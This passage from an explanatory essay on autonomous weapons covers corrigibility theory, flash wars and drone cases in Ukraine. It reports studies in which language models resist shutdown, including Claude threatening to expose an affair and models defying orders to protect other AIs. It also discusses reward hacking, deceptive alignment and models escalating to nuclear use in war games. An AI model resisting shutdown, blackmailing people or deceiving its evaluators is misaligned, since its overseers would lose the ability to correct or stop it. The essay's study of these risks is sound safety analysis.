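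Nate Soares and colleagues studied compensation of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015), which made "corrigible" the usual word for a system that lets people correct it. Thorstad (2026) lists their four conditions in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Compensation can stop an agent from fighting over the button, but Soares and colleagues found that an agent indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working, so it fails the repair condition. None of the designs they examined met all four conditions.

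A more recent proposal makes an agent indifferent to how long it operates. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained programs to collect coins on a small grid where pressing a button changed the length of the game. The programs learned to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and to collect coins efficiently in either. An agent like this has no reason to resist a recall that merely shortens its run. Thorstad objects that this greatly reduces performance, because a longer run is often better for the user too. In his example, an ordinary program always presses the button to get a second coin, while the indifferent one often does not, however many coins the longer game offers.

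### A machine that is unsure what its user wants

In the recall calculation, the drone treats an order to return only as a loss of points. But a commander usually has a reason for the order, and it may be that the next target is a mistake. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues based a model on this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

In the game, a machine is considering an action whose value to its user is *U*. The machine doesn't know *U*, only how probable its different values are. It can act at once, which is worth E[*U*], the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also defer, meaning that it announces the action and lets the user decide. A user who knows *U* will allow the action if *U* is positive and switch the machine off if it is negative, so deferring is worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or zero.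 The result is

$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0)$$

The proof is that the larger of *U* and zero is never less than either, so its average can't be less than zero or the average of *U*.

Suppose a drone has found a convoy that has a 0.6 probability of being enemy artillery and a 0.4 probability of carrying aid. Destroying artillery is worth +10 to the commander, and attacking an aid convoy is worth −30. Attacking at once has an expected value of 6 − 12 = −6, and switching off has a value of 0. Deferring to the commander has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the commander would allow an attack on artillery but stop one on an aid convoy. The drone therefore does best by deferring, which gives it an incentive to keep the communication link open.

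The model makes several assumptions that are each doubtful in war, including that the machine values what its user values and is uncertain what that is. A drone that scores 10 points per target meets neither condition, because its score is fixed and a recall carries no information about how many points a target is worth. If a machine is certain that *U* is +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so even the smallest penalty for asking is enough to make it act alone. It may also be certain and wrong, for example because its designers left civilian deaths out of its estimate of what the commander wants.

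The machine's reason to defer also depends on the commander deciding correctly. Suppose the convoy is instead artillery with probability 0.9 and aid with probability 0.1. Attacking at once is then worth 9 − 3 = 6, and deferring to a commander who is always right is worth 9. If the commander makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth 9 − 12*e*, which is less than 6 when *e* is greater than 0.25. By the machine's own estimate, it would then do better to ignore him. A high estimate of human error would not be absurd, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and got it wrong.

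Asking also takes time. In this example, if the commander were never wrong, a delay that took away more than 3 points would have the same effect as a commander who was wrong too often. Sven Neth (2025) adds two more general doubts: a machine might not value new information in the way the model requires, and it might not expect to learn people's real preferences from what they do.

Hadfield-Menell's machine obeys its user only as long as it calculates that the user is better informed. Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that accepts correction even when it calculates that its programmers are wrong. The second property is safer for a weapon, because a commander most needs to be able to recall it when it has high confidence in a wrong conclusion. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that property in a capable system.

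### How far the argument generalises

An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final goal, such as staying switched on. Some writers conclude from this that most goal-directed machines would resist shutdown, whatever their goals. Thorstad thinks this argument needs much stronger premises. A machine may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Resisting shutdown would serve some of its goals and damage others, so whether it would resist depends on what those goals are and how much weight each has.

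Thorstad makes a similar point against Thornley's theorem with the example of his dog. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when Thorstad asks. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request changes the situation because it is evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to disobeying it.

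Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) reach the pessimistic conclusion with a different argument. They assume that training fixes a system's behaviour only in the situations it has met, and that every set of rewards consistent with its training is equally likely. In a new situation, shutting down is one option among many. For each set of rewards that favours shutting down, swapping two values gives an equally likely set that favours carrying on. With enough options, nearly all the possible sets favour carrying on. Thorstad replies that modern systems do apply what they learn in one situation to others. He writes that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

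Thorstad asks whether machines would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and his objections are good ones for that question. Some of his reassurance doesn't apply to the much smaller problem of a weapon that might kill its operator, because he relies on systems that have learned about human wishes, theft and snakes from broad experience. A drone trained only to score points for targets hasn't learned about such things, and its goals don't include respect for anyone's preferences. But a drone that narrow probably can't work out that its operator is an obstacle.

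### Which technical risks need a planning machine

In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Alycia Colijn and Heramb Podar apply this research directly to weapons. They list nine risks and argue that the diplomats negotiating in Geneva put too much faith in testing and human control. Some of the risks are ordinary recognition problems, while others could arise only in a much more capable machine. One way to separate them is to ask whether each could affect a bare target classifier, a program that labels pictures, connected to a fixed rule that fires the weapon when the label is "tank".

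| Risk on the list | Could a bare target classifier have it? | What else the system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box decisions that nobody can explain | Yes | Nothing |
| Behaviour that tests cannot fully measure | Yes | Nothing |
| Degradation as conditions change | Yes | Nothing |
| No understanding of human values | Yes | Nothing |
| Reward hacking | Hardly | A choice of actions that affect its score |
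| Specification gaming | Hardly | A choice of actions that affect its score |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Only as a misleading visual cue | A goal that it pursues over several steps |
| Stop button problem | No | A model of its own shutdown and a means of preventing it |
| Deceptive alignment | No | A model of how people are judging it |

The first four entries are mostly further reasons why a weapon might hit the wrong thing. Degradation, for instance, could set in as uniforms change during a long war. Colijn and Podar also imagine a drone that finds its target in a crowded marketplace and attacks without regard for the civilians, which a classifier with a firing rule could already do today.

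Colijn and Podar use "reward hacking" to mean exploiting a measure that only roughly tracks what people want, which is hard to distinguish from specification gaming. In their example, commanders task a system with reducing gunfire noise in a conflict zone, and it starts attacking building sites and celebratory fireworks. The system needs some freedom to choose what to attack, but it doesn't need any information about its operator. Their example of goal misgeneralisation is less convincing. A surveillance drone tracks aid convoys because it classifies them as suspicious, which sounds like misidentification by a drone that still has the right goal.

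Only the last two entries match the popular idea of rebellion. Colijn and Podar illustrate the stop button problem with commanders who try to recall a unit as a situation calms down. The unit carries on because the order contradicts its objective to "defend at all costs". Their example of deceptive alignment is a surveillance system that performs accurately in tests, then reports false enemies in the field so that nobody shuts it down for poor performance. They present both as scenarios and give no case of a weapon doing either.

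*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to distinguish between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, while in passive loss of control people stop overseeing it properly. The Patriot crews who had learned to trust the computer are an example of passive loss. Only two of Colijn and Podar's nine risks, the stop button problem and deceptive alignment, are clearly active.

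### Shutdown experiments on language models

Of today's systems, large language models are the most likely to have a usable model of their operators and their own shutdown, because both subjects appear constantly in the text they learn from. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen of them in what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment so far. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

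Nobody had instructed the models in those trials to accept the shutdown. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. With a clearer instruction to shut down even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad reads most of the results for the other twelve models as evidence against widespread resistance.

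*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that resistance increased when Schlatter's team moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. This would be a problem for an arms manufacturer, which would presumably want to put a rule about obeying recalls there.

A Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally suspected that the models were simply confused about which instruction took priority. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter measure than Schlatter's and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save work before shutting down.

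| Version of the experiment | Share of Gemini's 1,000 trials with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the user's instructions | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions also put shutdown first and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| The shutdown order comes only after the task is complete | 100% |

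With the clarified instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 trials each. When Gemini did not comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the maths or avoid losing its progress. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, and that the experiment was more a warning about accidents than about models with their own agenda. It did not claim that its wording would work everywhere. Even in the same setting, 1,000 trials without a failure are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

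A reader of the post objected that the team had set aside the worrying part. The reader argued that the models had worked out that shutdown would get in the way of their goal, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts, and that the clear instruction had merely outweighed this reasoning. The reader added that developers could not write an instruction for every such case. A member of the team replied that a model may reason this way about one assigned task without having a general tendency to preserve itself, and that the experiment gave no evidence of such a tendency.

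For a weapon, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The drone in the recall calculation has no survival drive either, only a task that a recall would interrupt. If a drone ignores a recall because it cannot determine which order takes priority, its commander has still lost control of it. In the DeepMind results, a few plain sentences fixed the problem in three models, but orders in battle often conflict or arrive incomplete.

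In February 2026, Palisade Research, the organisation behind Schlatter's study, published *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, which describes a test in the physical world. A language model used a robot dog's camera and movement commands to patrol a room. The room contained a large red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN", which, when pressed, would shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it in the simulated trials.

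Ten physical trials are very few, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, the test shows that a language model can carry this behaviour over from a maths exercise to a machine that moves. The result also depended on the researchers' decision to run the button through software that the model could change. A switch that cut the power would not have relied on the model.

In another experiment, which Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a study by researchers at two University of California campuses, who tested seven models in scenarios where following an order would shut down another AI.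 Models defied instructions in order to protect the other system, a behavior the researchers call "peer preservation". According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns in human writing about protecting others. If so, a model could resist an order to shut down another weapon even if the order did not threaten the model itself.

*The Law of Stop* notes that the dilemmas in such studies are stylised, that nobody knows how often the behaviour occurs in real use, and that models often treat the scenario as a possible test. In 89% of the non-compliant trials in the advance-warning version of the DeepMind experiment, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. A model that treats the notice as a puzzle may resist more than it would in real use, but a model that recognises a safety test may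 also behave better than it otherwise would. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often. The measured rates could therefore be too high or too low.

A language model's resistance also takes effect only when the surrounding program executes the text it produces, as *The Law of Stop* explains. Engineers who put such a model in a weapon could keep the recall receiver and the power switch outside the model's control. The weapon would then stop regardless of what the model's calculations favoured, provided the signal arrived.

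## How weapons reacting to one another could start a war nobody chose

A weapon that obeys every recall order can still help start a war, because the order may come too late. If two hostile forces both let their weapons return fire automatically, the weapons can fight a battle before anyone on either side has decided to fight. Nobody has documented a "flash war" of this kind, so the concern is based on analogies, near misses and simulations.

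### A battle in a few minutes

Imagine two navies patrolling a disputed strait with armed, uncrewed boats. Both have programmed their boats to return fire and alert their squadron, which then treats every enemy boat nearby as hostile. These rules would look like sensible self-defence in an exercise. Then a sensor on one boat mistakes a fishing vessel's flare for gunfire.

| Time after the flare | What the boats do | What people know |
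|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The first boat fires at the nearest enemy boat | Nothing |
| 5 seconds | The enemy boat returns fire and alerts its squadron | Nothing |
| 30 seconds | Both squadrons are firing | Duty officers see an alarm |
| 3 minutes | Half the boats have sunk, and a missile has hit a crewed ship | Officers on both sides report an enemy attack |
| 20 minutes | The remaining boats run out of ammunition | Ministers learn that sailors are dead |

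The times are invented, but a person reviewing the alarm would have the same problem even if the real intervals were much longer. Both governments now have genuine recordings of enemy fire. Either navy could have ordered its own boats to stop, but that would have made them easy targets, and neither navy could stop both squadrons at once.

How fast the shooting grows depends on both sides' rules together. Suppose one navy's boats answer each shot with *a* shots and the other's answer each with *b*. After *n* full exchanges, one mistaken shot has led to a volley of

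$$(ab)^n$$

If *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the firing dies away. If *b* is 1.5 instead, the product is 1.8, and ten exchanges turn one shot into about 357. The first navy's rule is the same in both cases, so the navy can't learn from its own tests whether the rule is safe without knowing *b*, which the enemy keeps secret.

In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs created the same kind of feedback loop on Amazon. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. The price of a textbook about flies rose above $23 million before a person stepped in.

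### The crash of 6 May 2010

The usual analogy for a flash war is a large failure of automated trading on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m. that day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

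High-frequency traders' programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This reselling raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The futures lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones average was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

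At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago exchange halted trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by about 3 p.m. most shares had returned to sensible levels. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. People still argue about the cause. The Chicago exchange objected to the emphasis on one seller. In 2016 a British trader pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and American prosecutors said those orders had contributed to the crash.

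The crash is a good example of programs that each followed their instructions and together did something nobody wanted. But the exchange could halt buyers and sellers with a single command and undo the trades afterwards, whereas enemies have no shared authority to stop them, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Pausing also made the crash worse, because many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved sharply, which left fewer buyers. Weapons that paused would calm a battle.

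Physical weapons are also slower than trades. Missiles take time to arrive, and boats run out of ammunition. A flash war would probably last minutes or hours, which would give people a somewhat better chance to intervene than the traders had.

### What Petrov did with a few minutes

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for rocket exhaust.

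The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be too strong, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have waited for the radar too. But a false report would have reached the Soviet leadership at a bad time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and Moscow feared a surprise attack.

Like Petrov, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a computer's warning and a short time to judge it, but they believed the computer. Petrov knew what a real American attack would probably look like, which the warning system did not take into account. A program that retaliated whenever the satellites reported a launch would have had no such check. But Petrov also had minutes to think, because a missile takes roughly half an hour to fly from the United States to the Soviet Union. In the strait, an officer with the same judgement would have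 seen the alarm only after both squadrons had started firing.

### Gubrud's case that the danger is war itself

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, doubts that people can be relied on to stop such a battle. In *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2016 guest post for IEEE Spectrum, he writes that the real threat from killer robots is war, rather than an evil machine with its own reasons. His interest began in 1988, when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Gubrud thinks human error was decisive, but that the crew, under time pressure, also relied too much on complex automation.

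Gubrud expects an arms race to leave networks of autonomous weapons facing one another at the brink of war. Teams on opposing sides will have designed them in secret, so nobody will have tested how they interact. A malfunction or an unforeseen interaction could then start a war and escalate it faster than people can control. Scharre suggested that rival states negotiate "rules of the road" and keep people in the networks as fail-safes. Gubrud replies that staying calm while machines report an attack is a lot to ask of people. By the time they have identified a false alarm, the weapons may have started a real attack.

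The argument assumes that governments would let weapons open fire without approval in a crisis, which they might refuse to do. There is evidence that they would be tempted. Gubrud quotes Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, who said the United States might need to "delegate authority to machines" because people can't operate at the same speed. Gubrud doesn't estimate how often such a confrontation would end in war, and it is hard to see what he could have based an estimate on.

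Autonomous weapons could also make war more likely without any accident, by making governments more willing to fight. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that even if these weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional forces would, a government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer of its own people and so faces less political opposition to an attack. This makes invading a much weaker country easier to defend at home, and it encourages small clashes between equally matched countries that could grow.

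Better engineering doesn't help here, because a more capable weapon replaces more soldiers. Such a weapon could also save lives in each war while increasing total deaths. If deaths per war fell by 40% but wars became twice as common, total deaths would rise by 20%. In this argument, somebody chooses the first clash, though perhaps not the larger war that follows.

### The case that automation steadies a crisis

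A government that has lost no soldiers is under less pressure to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike back but called off the attack, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided differently if a crew had died. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested the idea in war games and reported in 2022 that players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

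Uncrewed weapons could also give commanders more time. A commander with soldiers in danger has a reason to shoot first, while one with only machines at the front can accept losing some equipment to enemy fire and find out what happened before responding. Similarly, leaders could take an hour to check a missile warning if they had reliable automated defences and expected to survive the attack.

This depends on how armed forces program the machines. The navies in the strait had no sailors on their boats and could have programmed the boats to hold fire, but a navy that expects to lose its whole squadron in the first minute will be reluctant to do that. Uncrewed machines may also lead to more incidents, since Iran was perhaps more willing to fire on a drone than it would have been to fire on a piloted aircraft.

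Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, offer a way to combine these effects. They break the risk that smaller wars lead to a war between great powers into four factors:

$$R_{war} \times R_{inv} \times R_{esc} \times (1 - R_{de})$$

The risk of a great-power war nobody chose can be estimated by multiplying four factors: the rate of smaller wars, the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, the share of those in which pressure to escalate builds, and the share of those in which leaders fail to calm things down. Suppose uncrewed weapons double the number of wars but halve the share in which pressure builds, so that the two effects cancel out. If faster fighting also reduces leaders' success at calming things down from 95% to 90%, the last factor doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, and so does the overall risk. Slightly reducing the time for diplomacy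 could therefore outweigh a large reduction in the pressure to escalate.

Those numbers are only illustrations, and Kempkey and colleagues estimate the direction of changes, not their size. In their view, the great powers avoided war with each other during the Cold War partly because they communicated directly and had hours to make decisions. On balance, they think AI is somewhat likely to make proxy wars more dangerous, although better technology for managing crises could limit the effect.

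### War games with language models

Since 2024 researchers have also let language models play the leaders in simulated crises. Several later experiments build on the one reported in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes it, each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, played all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack.

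All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Violent and nuclear actions were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The model that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on people's ratings of its answers. All five models are now obsolete.

Elbaum and Panter thought the alarm was premature and repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words to its instructions, asking it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons. Even with the added words, the games became somewhat more violent over the 14 days. They tested only one model, with ten runs for each version.

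The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear superpowers, against one another and against copies of themselves, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from 30 options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Sometimes the simulation replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and told only the side that had made the choice that this was an accident.

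In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and in 76% the play reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The 95% in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is a separate finding, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals such as alerts. The models differed considerably:

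| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war. Both times its actions led to one, it had picked something less extreme and the accident rule escalated it. This is the part of the experiment closest to a flash war, since the opponent saw only the attack and had no way to know that it was unintended. Threats also did little to calm the games, as opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline.

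The rules of Payne's game may explain much of this. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that gained enough territory won the game, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate. Payne says that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the work had not been peer-reviewed.

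GPT-5.2 looked much more restrained in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 scenarios to eight models as multiple-choice questions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, though nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model. Payne's results differ partly because his games gave models repeated chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons in more than a quarter of such games. The rules and the pressure of the game presumably account for most of the remaining difference.

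Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. The models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% their answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may reflect real strategy, and they had no human answers for comparison.

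A simulated leader's choice is weak evidence of what a fielded weapon would do. The Harpy cannot weigh a nuclear threat, and Jensen and colleagues say their questions do not resemble how anyone would use a model in practice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists.

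The experiments are more relevant to that advice. If both sides' models kept recommending a stronger reply, the same feedback as in the strait could develop between two headquarters. In TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, the security researcher James Johnson warns that AI agents could amplify each other's responses in this way. This would happen over hours or days, though, so people would have many chances to reject the advice.

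### From a skirmish to a nuclear war

A flash war on its own would probably be limited, because the weapons in the area would run out of ammunition or targets. It would become a catastrophe if governments then treated the battle as a deliberate attack and sent in the rest of their forces. A long conventional war between major powers could kill millions of people, but leaders would have to keep choosing to fight it after the first hour.

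Nuclear war would require a further decision, which an automated battle could make more likely. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes repeated simulations in which leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a regional conventional war, well before their state was close to collapse. A country that lost most of its fleet in one automated battle could be in that position the same day. This is an inference from simulations, since no nuclear-armed state has been in that situation.

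Even a full nuclear war would not necessarily cause human extinction. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, as soot from burning cities blocked the sunlight that crops need. More than a billion people would still be alive. Other scientists think the fires would put much less soot into the upper atmosphere. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, using a term that covers the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Weapons reacting to one another could therefore contribute to the deaths of billions if people also made several terrible decisions, but extinction would require effects on the climate or society well beyond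 those in Xia's estimate.

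## What today's weapons can do, and what a rebellion would require

An autonomous weapon could kill its own crew, or help start a war, without any aim of its own. In a rebellion, the machine would have to turn on people deliberately and keep going when they tried to stop it. Specialists usually answer that no weapon in service could do this, and that the fear applies to a general AI that does not yet exist. The war in Ukraine is the best place to check the claim about current weapons, because both armies are trying to remove the operator from the attack.

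### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with nobody controlling them. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. A Ukrainian news report, Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, gives the details. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes to a chosen stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to a fully autonomous "Terminator" mode, with the task of destroying everything their recognition software picked out there. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

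The evidence for this is thin. Kokhanovskyy is the only source, he sells drone technology, and there is no video of the attack. The piloted drones showed the results but not what caused them, and soldiers die and trucks burn for many reasons on that part of the front. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test around mid-2024, while Главком places it two years ago but during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the one around Bakhmut was in 2023. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will, because its official position is that it does not field such weapons. Kokhanovskyy said the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the last stage of an attack had prevented wider use, though officials were discussing with arms companies whether to relax it.

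If the story is true, the drones did what their operators had sent them to do. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) stresses that somebody purposely switched them to this mode and that no AI had gone rogue. But the order was alarmingly broad. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The software might have failed to distinguish a Ukrainian patrol that had strayed into the area from a Russian one, and nobody could have called the drones off.

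### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian case. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had chosen its final target itself, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) gives the evidence. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together that day, and none was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars inside such drones. The one in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the stored terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and read code that, they said, showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

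The experts think that an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to pick out a target there, such as propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target. On that account, the drone chose the kind of target its users wanted, and the three people died because it flew badly.

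Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the minicomputer in each, and Nvidia confirmed the hardware's identity from the pictures. But the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, and the investigators all came from one side of the war. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence that it chose its own target, because a cruise missile can also fly to a fixed point without a communications link. The conclusion that the drone chose its target rests mainly on its code, and nobody outside Ukraine seems to have published an analysis of that code.

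Even according to the Ukrainian account, a person chose the petrol station. The tanks there might well count as a "specific target group" under the American directive, which would make the drone only semi-autonomous. The ten Ukrainian drones had no such group, because their orders were to attack anything in an area.

Most drones on both sides do less than this. Meduza reports that until now the two armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen. A Ukrainian system for intercepting Russia's Shahed attack drones reportedly automates 95% of the process (Zavadska, *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, 2026), but that figure means little unless it is clear whether the decision to attack is in the other 5%. Software from the American startup Swarmer lets small groups of drones decide among themselves which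 attacks first, and when. A human still sets the target, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, and one officer's unit has used the software more than 100 times. In November 2026 the news agency AFP described fully autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread use, though it added that analysts had noted their use by Russia in Ukraine and by the United States in Iran (*Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, Gulf News, 2026).

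### What a revolt would take

To rebel in any serious sense, a weapon would need a goal that outlasts its mission, some model of the people who control it, the ability to plan well ahead, access to other systems, and a way to keep itself running.

The Zaporizhzhia drone's task ended when it exploded. A weapon could have a wrong goal from the start, like the program that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, but one that destroys itself cannot pursue that goal for long. A reusable weapon could, and it might also acquire new goals if it kept learning, though most AI systems do not. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which learn from a fixed set of data, from continual learners, which keep updating after deployment. It notes that neither of the Ukrainian cases involved a weapon that was adapting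 to the battlefield. Continual learning would make testing much less useful, because the version in use would no longer be the one that passed the test, and an enemy could feed the weapon misleading experience. Such a weapon might start attacking the wrong vehicles, which would be a dangerous targeting error rather than a rebellion.

A weapon represents its operator even more crudely. These drones learn to recognise broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Such a program can at most classify its operator as a person. It cannot represent that this person gives the orders, so it cannot single him out as an obstacle. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna, so it could not have received a recall order, let alone disobeyed one. Removing the radio link ends people's control of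 the drone, which also removes any reason a machine might have to fight them for control.

Some military programs are very good at planning over short periods. Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* mentions a simulated dogfight in which a program beat a human F-16 pilot in all five rounds. Manoeuvres in such a fight last seconds or minutes. A revolt would need plans that ran for days or weeks, and the machine would have to hide them until it was ready, because users who discovered them could stop launching it.

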